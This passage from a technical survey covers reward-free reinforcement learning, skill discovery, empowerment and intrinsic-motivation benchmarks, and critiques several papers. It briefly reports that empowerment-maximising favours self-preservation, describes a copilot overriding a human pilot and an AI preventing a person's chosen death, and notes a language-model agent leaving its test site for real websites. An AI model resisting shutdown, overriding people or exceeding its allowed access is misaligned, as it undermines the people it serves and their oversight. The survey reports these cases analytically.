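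Recent work has tried to achieve coverage outside small finite environments. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) considers agents that can't use their stored data once the reward arrives, so they carry over only their learned behaviour. It trains a single policy to spread its visits over a learned representation of the environment, though so far only in simple environments with discrete actions. *SUN* (2026) contrasts uniform coverage with learning policies that can reach every reachable goal. An agent with such policies wouldn't need to plan from scratch when given a goal.

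### Learning skills in advance

*Skill discovery* also prepares behaviour rather than data. The agent learns a set of policies, called skills, and picks one at random at the start of each episode. It maximises the mutual information between its choice of skill and the states it visits, so that an observer could guess the skill from those states. One skill might take a robot to the kitchen and another to the study.

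Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what such agents learn. They represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, and treat these shares as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per state. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, called a *polytope*. If rewards depend only on states, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so for every reward some corner of the polytope is optimal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the learned skills are always at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward.

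But the skills don't include the best policy for every reward. Suppose the robot takes a lift with three buttons. The lift stops at a random floor, with these probabilities, and the robot stays there.

| Button | Kitchen | Study | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Study | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Attic | 45% | 45% | 10% |

An agent that maximises mutual information learns to use only the first two buttons, each half the time. On average it ends up in the kitchen 47.5% of the time, in the study 47.5% and in the attic 5%. The attic button's results are so close to this average (a divergence of 0.03 bits, compared with 0.67 for each of the others) that using it would make the skills harder to tell apart. Yet the attic button would double the chance of getting a parcel to the attic, from 5% to 10%.

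This problem gets worse in larger environments. All the skills that the agent uses must be equally far from their average, and apart from special cases, at most $S$ corners can satisfy this condition, where $S$ is the number of states. With $A$ actions, the polytope can have as many as $A^S$ corners. For example, with ten states and two actions, there could be 1,024 corners but at most ten skills.

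Eysenbach and colleagues' positive result is about the average of the skills. Suppose the agent starts with a distribution $\rho$ over states and, once it knows the reward $r$, changes to a new distribution $\rho'$. They define its total cost as

$$\left(\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[r]\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho' \,\|\, \rho)$$

The part in brackets is the reward lost by not acting optimally, where $\rho^+$ ranges over all the distributions the agent could achieve. The last term is the penalty for adapting, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution $\rho'$ and the starting distribution. If an adversary picks the reward and the agent responds with the best $\rho'$, the average distribution of the skills is the starting distribution with the lowest penalty. The adversary can make the reward arbitrarily large, so the agent has to adapt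 fully, and the worst reward is the one whose best policy has the distribution furthest from the starting one.

With the lift, adapting from the average takes at most 0.67 bits, whereas a robot that always pressed the kitchen button would need about 3.5 bits to switch to the study button.

The result depends heavily on this measure of adaptation. A robot that presses the buttons of the 20-step lock at random needs about a million episodes, on average, to find the combination. Yet going from random pressing to opening the lock every time is a change of at most about 20 bits on this measure. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised, since it leaves out how the agent collects data and how it would change its policy to produce the new distribution.

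Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, consider a more realistic kind of adaptation, in which the agent picks whichever of its learned skills gets the most reward. They assume a finite environment in which each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. They prove that the best skill's average reward is then at least about half the mutual information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a robot that can reliably go to any of three rooms, the mutual information is 1.10 nats, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of a little over 0.5. The actual average is about 1.47, compared with zero for a robot that picks a skill without knowing the reward.

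Ji and colleagues also show that skills with more mutual information can be less useful. This can happen even in a finite environment, since the theorem only guarantees a minimum. In continuous environments, mutual information can be completely unrelated to usefulness. For instance, a robot might have 1,024 skills that each stop at a different point within the same centimetre of floor. An observer with precise enough measurements could tell them all apart, which gives 10 bits of mutual information, but the differences don't matter for delivering a parcel. There is also no useful guarantee if rewards differ mainly in ways that the skills don't control.

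### What the theorems assume

The bounds for reward-free exploration grow with $S^2$, and real environments have enormous numbers of states. A house with 20 light switches has over a million states even if nothing else in it changes, which makes $S^2$ about 1.1 trillion. The lower bound is for the worst case, and a house in which each switch controls one lamp is much easier to learn, but only for an agent that assumes some structure in advance.

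Theorists have studied linear structure the most. In a linear environment, weighted sums of $d$ features of each state and action determine what happens next. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases to this setting, with an exploration reward based on the agent's uncertainty. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* quotes a sample complexity of order $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ for one linear setting, which doesn't depend on the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that not knowing the reward adds no difficulty in linear environments. This claim is compatible with the extra factor of $S$ in finite environments, because it concerns the hardest cases among all linear environments, where learning is harder even with a known reward. The linear results hold only if the features fit the environment,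 which isn't guaranteed for features of a robot's camera images.

The agent also has to observe the state, and the reward has to depend only on the states and actions it observes. If two rooms look the same to a robot, its counts will combine them. Practical methods have started to address this problem. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *forward-backward representations*, which use reward-free data to learn where the optimal policy for each possible reward would go, and mentions a 2025 extension to partially observable environments. These methods also reduce the planning needed once the reward is known.

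Resets are just as important. The systematic robot opens the lock within 21 episodes because the lock resets after every mistake. If the lock stayed jammed, the robot's first press would have an even chance of shutting it out permanently. Jin and colleagues' algorithm also spends many episodes learning to reach harmful states as reliably as possible, such as lying broken at the foot of the stairs. Without resets, the first fall might end its learning. The title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) suggests that avoiding such states needn't take many more episodes, but somebody still has to specify what counts as safe.

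All these guarantees also assume that exploration ends and that the agent then still has everything it needs from its data. An agent much smaller than its world can't rely on this. The delivery robot with one small map might receive a parcel for a district whose map it has already overwritten. It has to decide what to remember before it knows its goal, and whatever it decides, some goals will depend on what it left out.

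## Empowerment and control over future states

An agent that doesn't know its goal yet can prepare by keeping its options open, for example by waiting in a place from which it can easily reach many others. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of such options. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates their definition as

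$$\mathcal{E}_n=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n)$$

where $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions and $O_n$ is the observation that follows the last of them. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to what happens on the way. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information a line can carry however the sender uses it. (This has nothing to do with the capacity that an agent's memory and computation give it.) Here the agent sends a signal through its actions and receives it in its own later observations.

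### Counting reachable cells

Suppose a robot is in a room divided into a three-by-three grid of cells. It sees which cell it is in and can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Nothing is random, so the robot's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different cells it could end up in.

| Starting cell | Possible cells after one move | Bits | Possible cells after two moves | Bits |
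|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2.81 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

In the corner, two of the robot's four moves run into a wall and leave it where it is. If it chose among the four moves with equal probability, it would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when the three outcomes are equally likely.

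Noise reduces empowerment even when it doesn't reduce the number of reachable cells. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani simulate agents whose moves succeed 80% of the time and veer to each side 10% of the time. With those error rates, one-step empowerment at the centre of the room is 1.08 bits, compared with 2 bits without noise.

The number of steps also matters. Belikov describes a device that shows nothing after the first of two button presses, and after the second shows whether the two presses differed. Neither press alone carries any information about the display, so an agent that added up its one-step empowerment would get zero, even though the pair of presses carries 1 bit.

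The table also illustrates why control helps with many goals. If the robot has to be in a randomly chosen cell after two moves, it can always succeed from the centre, but only two times in three from a corner. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue more generally that if an agent will learn its goal later, some of the options it has kept open will probably turn out to be useful. They add that a broken agent has zero empowerment, so maximising empowerment favours self-preservation. In some simulations, agents that maximised only empowerment have balanced a pendulum or a bicycle upright, much as they would with a designer's reward.

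But the robot in the room had a complete map from the start. Moving to the centre gave it a good position but no new knowledge. A robot without a map would have to learn what its moves do before it could estimate its empowerment, and it could use that knowledge for other goals too.

### Goals in dead ends

Sometimes the goal is in a place with few exits. If a robot has to deliver a parcel to a study at the end of a corridor one cell wide, it can only stay or go back once it arrives, so its one-step empowerment there is 1 bit, compared with 2 bits in an open hall. A robot that maximises one-step empowerment would therefore wait in the hall with the parcel instead of delivering it.

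Catenacci Volpi and Polani combine empowerment with an external goal. Their *goal-directed empowerment* is the most information the agent's actions can carry while its expected return stays above a threshold:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

Here $A$ is a short sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state it leads to, and $Q(s,A)$ is the expected return from taking those actions in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In practice, a weight $\mu$ on the return is varied. At $\mu=0$ the agent maximises empowerment alone, and with a very large $\mu$ it takes the best route to the goal.

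The tests used grid worlds where each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches the goal. In one grid, the shortest route went through a narrow tunnel and every other route was much longer. With $\mu=0.03$, the agent stopped at the entrance. With $\mu=0.04$, it stopped one cell further in, and with $\mu=0.17$, it went through and reached the goal. In another grid, an agent that ignored the goal had 1.93 bits of empowerment on average over two steps and fell 1.78 points short of the best return. As $\mu$ increased, both figures fell towards zero, because an agent restricted to the best route usually has only one way to go.

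Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as a hedge by an agent that isn't sure its current goal is the real one. They tested whether hedging helps by running 10,000 simulations in which the goal moved to a random place after five to eight steps. One agent took the shortest route to the original goal, through a tunnel, and the other took a longer route through open space. After the move, the second agent did no worse than the first and perhaps slightly better. This is weak evidence for empowerment, particularly since the goal moved in every trial. If it had sometimes stayed where it was, the longer route would have lowered the second agent's score in those trials without any benefit.

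In a further experiment, the agent could reach one goal only through cells with an extra penalty and another only through cells where its moves often went wrong. An agent with $\mu=10.2$ took the noisy route, which maximised its expected return, while one with $\mu=6.7$ took the penalised route to keep control of its movements. Both agents first travelled up the middle of the grid, from where they could still reach either goal, and chose as late as they could.

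In all these experiments, the researchers computed the best possible returns in advance and gave them to the agent. The experiments therefore measure how much control an agent gives up when it pursues a goal, but they do not test whether seeking control would have taught it to reach the goal.

### Options that make no difference

As with learned skills, the outcomes that empowerment counts may differ in ways that don't matter to anyone. A dial with 256 settings gives a robot 8 bits of empowerment in a single action, so a robot that looks only one action ahead will prefer the dial to an open room. Belikov compares this to people getting hooked on computer games, which also respond immediately and predictably to many different actions. Similarly, if two agents exchange messages and each gives a different, predictable reply to each of 256 messages, both have 8 bits of empowerment per turn, even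 if they do nothing else.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve this problem and proposes changing its environment instead. If each action uses energy and a nearly empty battery makes the motors unreliable, the robot loses empowerment as its battery runs down, so it has to leave the dial to recharge. Other agents competing for the dial could also drive it away. The robot would then learn to find energy or deal with rivals, but it would learn to deliver parcels only if deliveries helped it do one of these.

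### Plasticity

Empowerment measures an agent's influence on its environment. Abel and colleagues use *plasticity* for the reverse, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. For a particular agent and environment over $n$ steps, with each action coming before the observation at the same step, it is

$$\mathcal{P}_n=\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\,A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that earlier observations add about the next action once the earlier actions are known. An agent that repeats one action forever, or follows a fixed script, has zero plasticity.

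Formally, agents and environments are the same kind of object, since each takes the history so far and produces the next symbol. Abel and colleagues therefore prove, almost directly from the definitions, that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, and Alice's influence on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

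Their second theorem is that the influences in the two directions over the same period add up to the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. Suppose an agent has two actions and observes a lamp that is either on or off. Over ten steps, its empowerment and plasticity can't total more than 10 bits. If the agent tosses a coin at each step and sets the lamp accordingly, all 10 bits are influence on the environment. If the lamp is instead on or off at random at each step and the agent copies each state in its next action, 9 bits are influence on the agent, because no action follows the lamp's last state. An agent therefore can't maximise empowerment and plasticity at the same time.

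This matters for competence after adaptation, which requires an agent to respond to what it observes. An agent that seeks complete control will go where its own actions determine everything, and there it will have nothing new to respond to. But the theorem still allows an agent to have some of both empowerment and plasticity, because the limit constrains only agents close to it and applies to the two over the same period. Abel and colleagues suggest that agents could alternate between phases of high plasticity and phases of high empowerment.

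Plasticity in this sense also differs from the ability to learn. In a deterministic environment every agent has zero plasticity, because its observations follow entirely from its own actions. A robot that explored a house with a fixed layout and used what it learned to deliver parcels would have no plasticity, but the same behaviour would count as plasticity if someone had picked the layout at random. Abel and colleagues propose variants that measure how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs, which would be closer to what people usually mean by learning.

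### Whether the best reward-seekers maximise empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, start from external reward rather than empowerment. They claim that an ideal agent that maximises such a reward also ends up maximising a form of empowerment. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future.

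*Variational* empowerment is an estimate that can't exceed the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi write it as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}=\mathcal{I}-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the true empowerment, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $\zeta$ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. As Self-AIXI learns, they argue, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence between them falls to zero. They conclude that the agent has maximised its variational empowerment.

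The conclusion doesn't follow, because the equation shows that the estimate of empowerment becomes accurate, not that true empowerment increases. Suppose a robot gets the most reward for standing in a dead end, where its true empowerment is 1 bit. As it learns this task, its estimate might rise from 0.4 bits to 1 bit, even though its true empowerment would be 2 bits in the hall next door.

The earlier steps also have problems. Hayashi and Takahashi rely on a theorem that Self-AIXI's expected return converges to AIXI's, but two policies can earn the same return with different actions, so equal returns don't guarantee that the divergence disappears. They also replace the probability of the actions given their final outcome with the policy's probability of choosing them, which can't depend on that outcome. Their rule for choosing actions includes a term meant to push the agent towards the optimal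 policy. When the term's weight $\lambda$ is positive, as it is in the main text, the term has the wrong sign and penalises the actions that the optimal policy favours. An appendix makes $\lambda$ positive in one place and negative in another.

Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge assuming that computation and memory are unlimited, that the agent can approximate empowerment, and that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. Even under these assumptions, the paper supports only an informal version of its claim, that an agent often needs control to earn reward. Theorems about power-seeking treat that version more carefully.

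### Empowerment as a substitute for other goals

In the blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that over a long enough period, empowerment can stand in for almost any goal. He proposes building AI that maximises the empowerment of humans, so that nobody has to specify human values in detail. People with very different long-term goals all benefit from health, knowledge, wealth and influence, he says, so the best plans for achieving those goals start in much the same way. He expresses this as

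$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

where $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $P$ measures someone's power, $V$ measures what they actually value, and $f$ is a planner that finds the best course of events. The closer the discount factor $\beta$ is to 1, the more the distant future counts. Cannell presents this as a consequence of existing theorems about convergence and says it holds for a wide class of values, but he doesn't prove it in the post.

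He also argues that curiosity is a means to empowerment, because an agent can't steer towards states with many options until it can predict what its actions do.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate power and never spend it. An example supports him. Suppose someone has £100 that doubles every year, and wants to buy as many meals as possible within ten years. The best plan is to save until the end and then spend all £102,400. A plan that maximises purchasing power would save in the same way but keep the money at the end, and so buy no meals. Over a longer period the two plans would match for longer, but the second would still buy no meals.

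Cannell replied that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value, and that an AI could learn their short-term preferences separately. That is a reasonable way to build a system, but by proposing it Cannell concedes that something other than empowerment has to determine when to stop preparing and what to do next.

Another commenter objected that people sometimes want to limit their own options, like tourists who board a submarine or protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The commenter cited an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the copilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft near the ground has fewer options. Cannell answered that the weight was badly chosen and the game too short, and that landing safely would preserve more options than hovering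 if fuel were limited and the crew had years of work ahead. This answer works for the spacecraft, but not for someone who wants to give up options permanently. The commenter JenniferRM imagined deciding to die after living 500 years. Cannell thought a properly aligned AI would prevent this, but she did not accept that.

Another objection is that empowerment counts control the agent can't use. One commenter imagined a box that encrypts a person's actions and lets the result decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no idea which action led to which outcome, and the definition of empowerment doesn't require them to know. Cannell raises a similar problem himself. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by the strict definition every user already has that option. He suggests counting only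 the futures an agent could realistically work out how to reach. This would make empowerment a much better indicator of competence, but mainly because the measure would include the agent's ability to plan.

### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the control that an agent exercises in practice instead of the maximum available to it. They wanted to evaluate language models that browse websites and use software tools without having to write large numbers of test tasks. Their *effective empowerment* is

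$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\,s_*\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $s_*$ is a randomly chosen later state, with nearer states more likely. In other words, it is how much an agent's action reveals about where the agent will end up, beyond what its current state already reveals.

Counting outcomes doesn't work well with text, because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, therefore converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It trains a network to pick out the text that came later from a set of candidates, once given the agent's action and once without it. The difference between the scores is the estimate of effective empowerment. In simple games where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94.

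In those games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and rewards fell too.

The results were more mixed in realistic settings. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen2.5 model on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites. They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

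| Benchmark | Relation between effective empowerment and average reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin | Rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: Shopping | None visible |
| WebArena: all four together | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Same order for all three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed |
| τ-bench: both together | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

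Each comparison involved only three or four models, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Still, the pooled WebArena correlation was higher than those for measures of behavioural variety, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

The exceptions resemble the problems with dials and messages. In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages, so their actions strongly affected what they saw next without helping the customer. In the Reddit tasks, the Qwen model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its effective empowerment while it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that the Shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page.

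The EELMA researchers expected empowerment to correlate with reward partly because of an earlier theorem that if rewards are uniformly distributed over states, empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward. The way they collected their data may also have contributed to the correlation. EELMA never uses the agents' goals, but the researchers gave the agents goals that varied. An agent that always took the same action in the same state would have zero effective empowerment, however capable it was, because knowing its action would add nothing to knowing its state. The agents' actions varied partly because their goals did, so an agent that reliably went wherever its goal required would tend to score well. To that extent, the measure reflected success at external goals.

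In a further test, Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and required agents to log in before they could do their tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones (true mutual information can't be negative on average, but the estimate can). The measure could therefore help people notice when an agent gains access to more of a system, and this use doesn't depend on predicting average performance.

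None of these agents was trained to maximise empowerment. The correlations suggest that agents that are better at tasks also tend to have more control over what happens next, but they don't show that training an agent to seek control would make it better at the tasks.

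## Measured performance on set tasks after intrinsic pretraining

For years, researchers ran experiments in two phases, intrinsic training and then set tasks, but their results were hard to compare because the tasks and learning algorithms differed. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a shared benchmark to fix this.

### The 2021 benchmark and its successor

Laskin and colleagues paired each of eight intrinsic objectives with the same learning algorithm. An agent first practised for 2 million steps, without any task reward, in one of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane, a four-legged robot, or an arm with a three-fingered gripper. It then had 100,000 steps to learn each of four tasks for that body, such as running or reaching for a particular corner. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2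 million steps.

The best objectives scored between 40% and 70%. When the agents received exact coordinates, an agent with no pretraining did about as well as most of the pretrained ones, given the same 100,000 steps. Pretraining helped more when the agents had to work from camera images, so much of the benefit probably came from learning to interpret images. Longer pretraining made no difference or lowered performance in 9 of 18 comparisons, which is some evidence against the view that these objectives steadily build general competence.

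*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) attributes the poor scores to what the agents kept from pretraining. Laskin and colleagues' agents kept their policy and their *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. Both had learned from the intrinsic reward, and a critic trained to estimate future surprise is of little use to an agent that now earns reward for running. But a world model remains valid when the reward changes, so Rajeswar and colleagues gave their agents one and kept it for the tasks. The table shows average scores from camera images after 100,000 steps of task training.

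| Agent | No pretraining | Intrinsic pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Without a world model | 18% | 39% |
| With a world model | 28% | 77% |
| With a world model and better methods of adapting and planning | Not reported | 94% |

Some results fell below the 94% average. On the four-legged robot's running task, the best agent scored 642 points, compared with 904 for an agent with the same kind of world model that trained on the task for 2 million steps. Practice on the task also remained important. Rajeswar and colleagues tested agents that learned to predict the task reward during pretraining and then planned without any practice. These agents beat an agent without pretraining that had practised for 100,000 steps, but fell well short of pretrained agents that had also practised.

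### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, by Reece Keller, Declan Kutscher and colleagues, extends this approach to 24 objectives. Nine are forms of curiosity, four reward visits to rarely seen states (the entropy family), and eleven reward control or distinguishable skills (the competency family, which includes versions of empowerment). Interactivity is not among them. The most similar objective is probably γ-Progress, which compares a predictor's errors with those of a slowly updated copy, but the predictions are about the environment rather than the agent's own behaviour.

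All 24 objectives run in the same agent, Dreamer, which learns a world model from its experience and trains its policies on short sequences that the model generates. The exploration policy learns only from the intrinsic reward. Keller and colleagues also prevent the intrinsic reward from updating the world model directly, so an objective can improve the model only by leading the agent to more useful experience.

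The agent has a second policy for the task. A *reward predictor* learns which situations earn task reward, and the task policy trains in imagination on these predictions. Neither the predictor nor the task policy affects where the agent explores.

This design isolates the value of the collected experience, but it puts skill discovery at a disadvantage because the task policy never receives the skills that the exploration policy has learned. A robot that had taught itself to open doors would have to relearn this in imagination, using its recorded experience. Low scores for skill-discovery objectives therefore mean that they collect less useful data, but the skills themselves might still have been useful.

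Keller and colleagues call a result "zero-shot" if the agent has collected no experience in pursuit of the task. The agent has still seen task rewards, because the environment supplies them during exploration and the reward predictor learns from them. Suppose somebody follows the delivery robot as it explores a house and notes at each step whether it would have earned a delivery fee. The robot ignores the notes when it chooses where to go, but later uses them to learn what counts as a delivery, and practises in its world model. If the fee can be earned only in the study and the robot never went there, none of the notes record a fee, and the robot can't learn the task from them.

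A zero-shot score in this sense therefore depends both on whether the agent found the rewards while exploring and on how well it learned its environment's dynamics. Jin and colleagues' theoretical agent does not have to find the rewards while exploring, because it receives the complete reward function afterwards.

### Scores before any task practice

Keller and colleagues first tested the agents on 25 simulated control tasks, giving them readings of the body's joints instead of camera images. After 1 million steps of exploration, agents trained on many of the intrinsic objectives matched an agent trained on the task reward. Scores were calculated as an *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the results and discards the rest, so an agent could fail six of the 25 tasks completely and still score 100%.

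Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources and crafts tools, was much harder than the control tasks. Many of its achievements depend on earlier ones. After 5 million steps, the best intrinsic objective reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task reward. Plain prediction error did well, but many of the entropy and competency objectives did no better than random exploration, which they had beaten on the control tasks.

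Keller and colleagues suspect that competency objectives struggle with images because they rely on estimates of mutual information, which are hard to make from complicated observations. The versions of empowerment they tested may also have had too short a horizon. These versions measure or approximate control over the next step, but making a stone pickaxe takes a long series of steps, few of which noticeably increase the player's immediate control.

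Images can't explain the whole drop in scores, because curiosity also worked well from images with the two-legged walker. In that experiment, the agents explored the environment for the standing task and then had to stand, walk and run. Keller and colleagues compared them with an agent whose experience came from learning to stand. Curiosity did best overall, and competency objectives did much worse than the other families from images. With joint readings, the best agents matched or nearly matched agents trained on each task. This transfer is modest, since the walker's body and the physics were the same for all three tasks.

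Results were more uneven across tasks for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The six tasks included moving a kettle, flicking a light switch and sliding a cabinet open. Agents pretrained with RND, a curiosity objective, opened the microwave every time. None of the 24 objectives produced an agent that could succeed with a hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL, an entropy objective, produced an agent that could work the bottom burner, and it succeeded 20% of the time.

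### Scores after task practice

Keller and colleagues also measured competence after adaptation. They kept each agent's world model and stored experience, gave it a new task policy, and let it practise the task. On Craftax, the best objective was Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies how different a state is from recent ones by how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps of practice, the NGU agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent without pretraining, which needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

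That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of pretraining. For one task, pretraining and practice take 5.5 million steps in total, compared with 3.1 million without pretraining. If pretraining helped as much on a second task, the totals for both tasks would be 6 million steps with pretraining and 6.2 million without. Pretraining on an intrinsic objective is therefore worthwhile if the agent will face several tasks in the same environment, or if experience without a task is much easier to collect than practice. The sixfold figure is approximate, because Keller and colleagues did not evaluate the two agents in exactly the same way.

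They attribute NGU's success to its two kinds of memory, which might suit a game in which achievements build on one another. But in their version, the short-term memory covers only the current imagined sequence, which lasts 15 steps, so NGU may help for some other reason.

The gains over starting from scratch, averaged over nine adaptation settings, varied greatly within each family. Each gain is a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task reward.

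| Objective | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | +25.8% |
| NGU | Curiosity | +23.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | +20.1% |
| Disagreement between predictors | Curiosity | +19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | +17.7% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | +0.8% |
| APT (modified) | Entropy | −1.7% |

The top and bottom rows both belong to the entropy family, so the choice of family matters less here than the details of the objective. Keller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, partly from a summary that compares the four best objectives in each family. That comparison favours curiosity over entropy because it drops the five weakest curiosity objectives and none of the entropy ones. The competency family came last even though its best four were chosen from eleven, so its low position is harder to attribute to this selection.

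More training in imagination can also make an agent worse at learning from practice. Keller and colleagues trained task policies in imagination for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates, using seven of the best objectives. For the walker, more updates improved scores before and after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the score before practice but lowered it afterwards. At 500,000 updates, the gain before practice had disappeared and the score after practice was much lower.

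Their explanation is that the world model is accurate about familiar situations but poor about the ones the agent needs to reach next. For example, a delivery robot that has explored only the ground floor might perfect a routine for it by practising in its world model, then keep using that routine when parcels need to go upstairs. This is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the number of updates. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were trained from scratch after exploration ended, whereas those with 500,000 had been learning throughout exploration, from a model that was still changing.

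### Intrinsic measures, task reward and human play

One can also check whether existing agents with high intrinsic scores do well at tasks. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded 2.1 billion steps of play in three Atari games and Minecraft. The agents included some that learned from the game's score, some from curiosity alone and some from both, as well as one that acted at random and one that did nothing. The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, then calculated three intrinsic measures for each agent in each game: the entropy of the images it saw, its information gain, and the mutual information between its actions and the next image, a form of empowerment.

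They compared these with task reward and with similarity to human play, defined as the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of images | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Entropy and information gain predicted human-like play better than task reward, which had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity. Matusch and colleagues suggest that intrinsic objectives may suit designers who want agents to behave like people. But they defined similarity only by the images players saw, without accounting for what players were trying to do, so the measure may partly reflect exploration. They also acknowledge that they had little human data and did not know what instructions the players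 had received.

The correlations with task reward varied widely between games, ranging from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout but from 0 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning. The agent with the most empowerment in Montezuma's Revenge, a curious agent that ignored the score, earned no points.

The agent that did nothing also inflates some of the correlations, because it scores zero on nearly everything. In Breakout, the correlation between empowerment and reward is 0.48 across all seven agents. Without the idle agent, the published values give a correlation of −0.32, while the correlation between entropy and reward remains high, at about 0.85. Neither figure is reliable with only six agents, but the comparison suggests that the empowerment measure mostly separated agents that acted from one that didn't.

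### Behavioural foundation models

A *behavioural foundation model* comes closer to strict zero-shot competence. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes it as an agent that learns from data without rewards in one environment and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for a wide range of reward functions, with no further learning or planning.

Many of these models use forward-backward representations. They rely on the fact that the value of an action depends on where it leads and on how rewarding those places are:

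$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

Here $M(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $r(s')$ is the reward there. Suppose going right from the hall leads to 2 expected visits to the kitchen and 5 to the study, while going left leads to 4 and 1. If the reward is 1 in the study and −1 in the kitchen, going right has a value of 3 and going left −3. If the rewards change, the robot can recalculate the values without learning anything new about the house.

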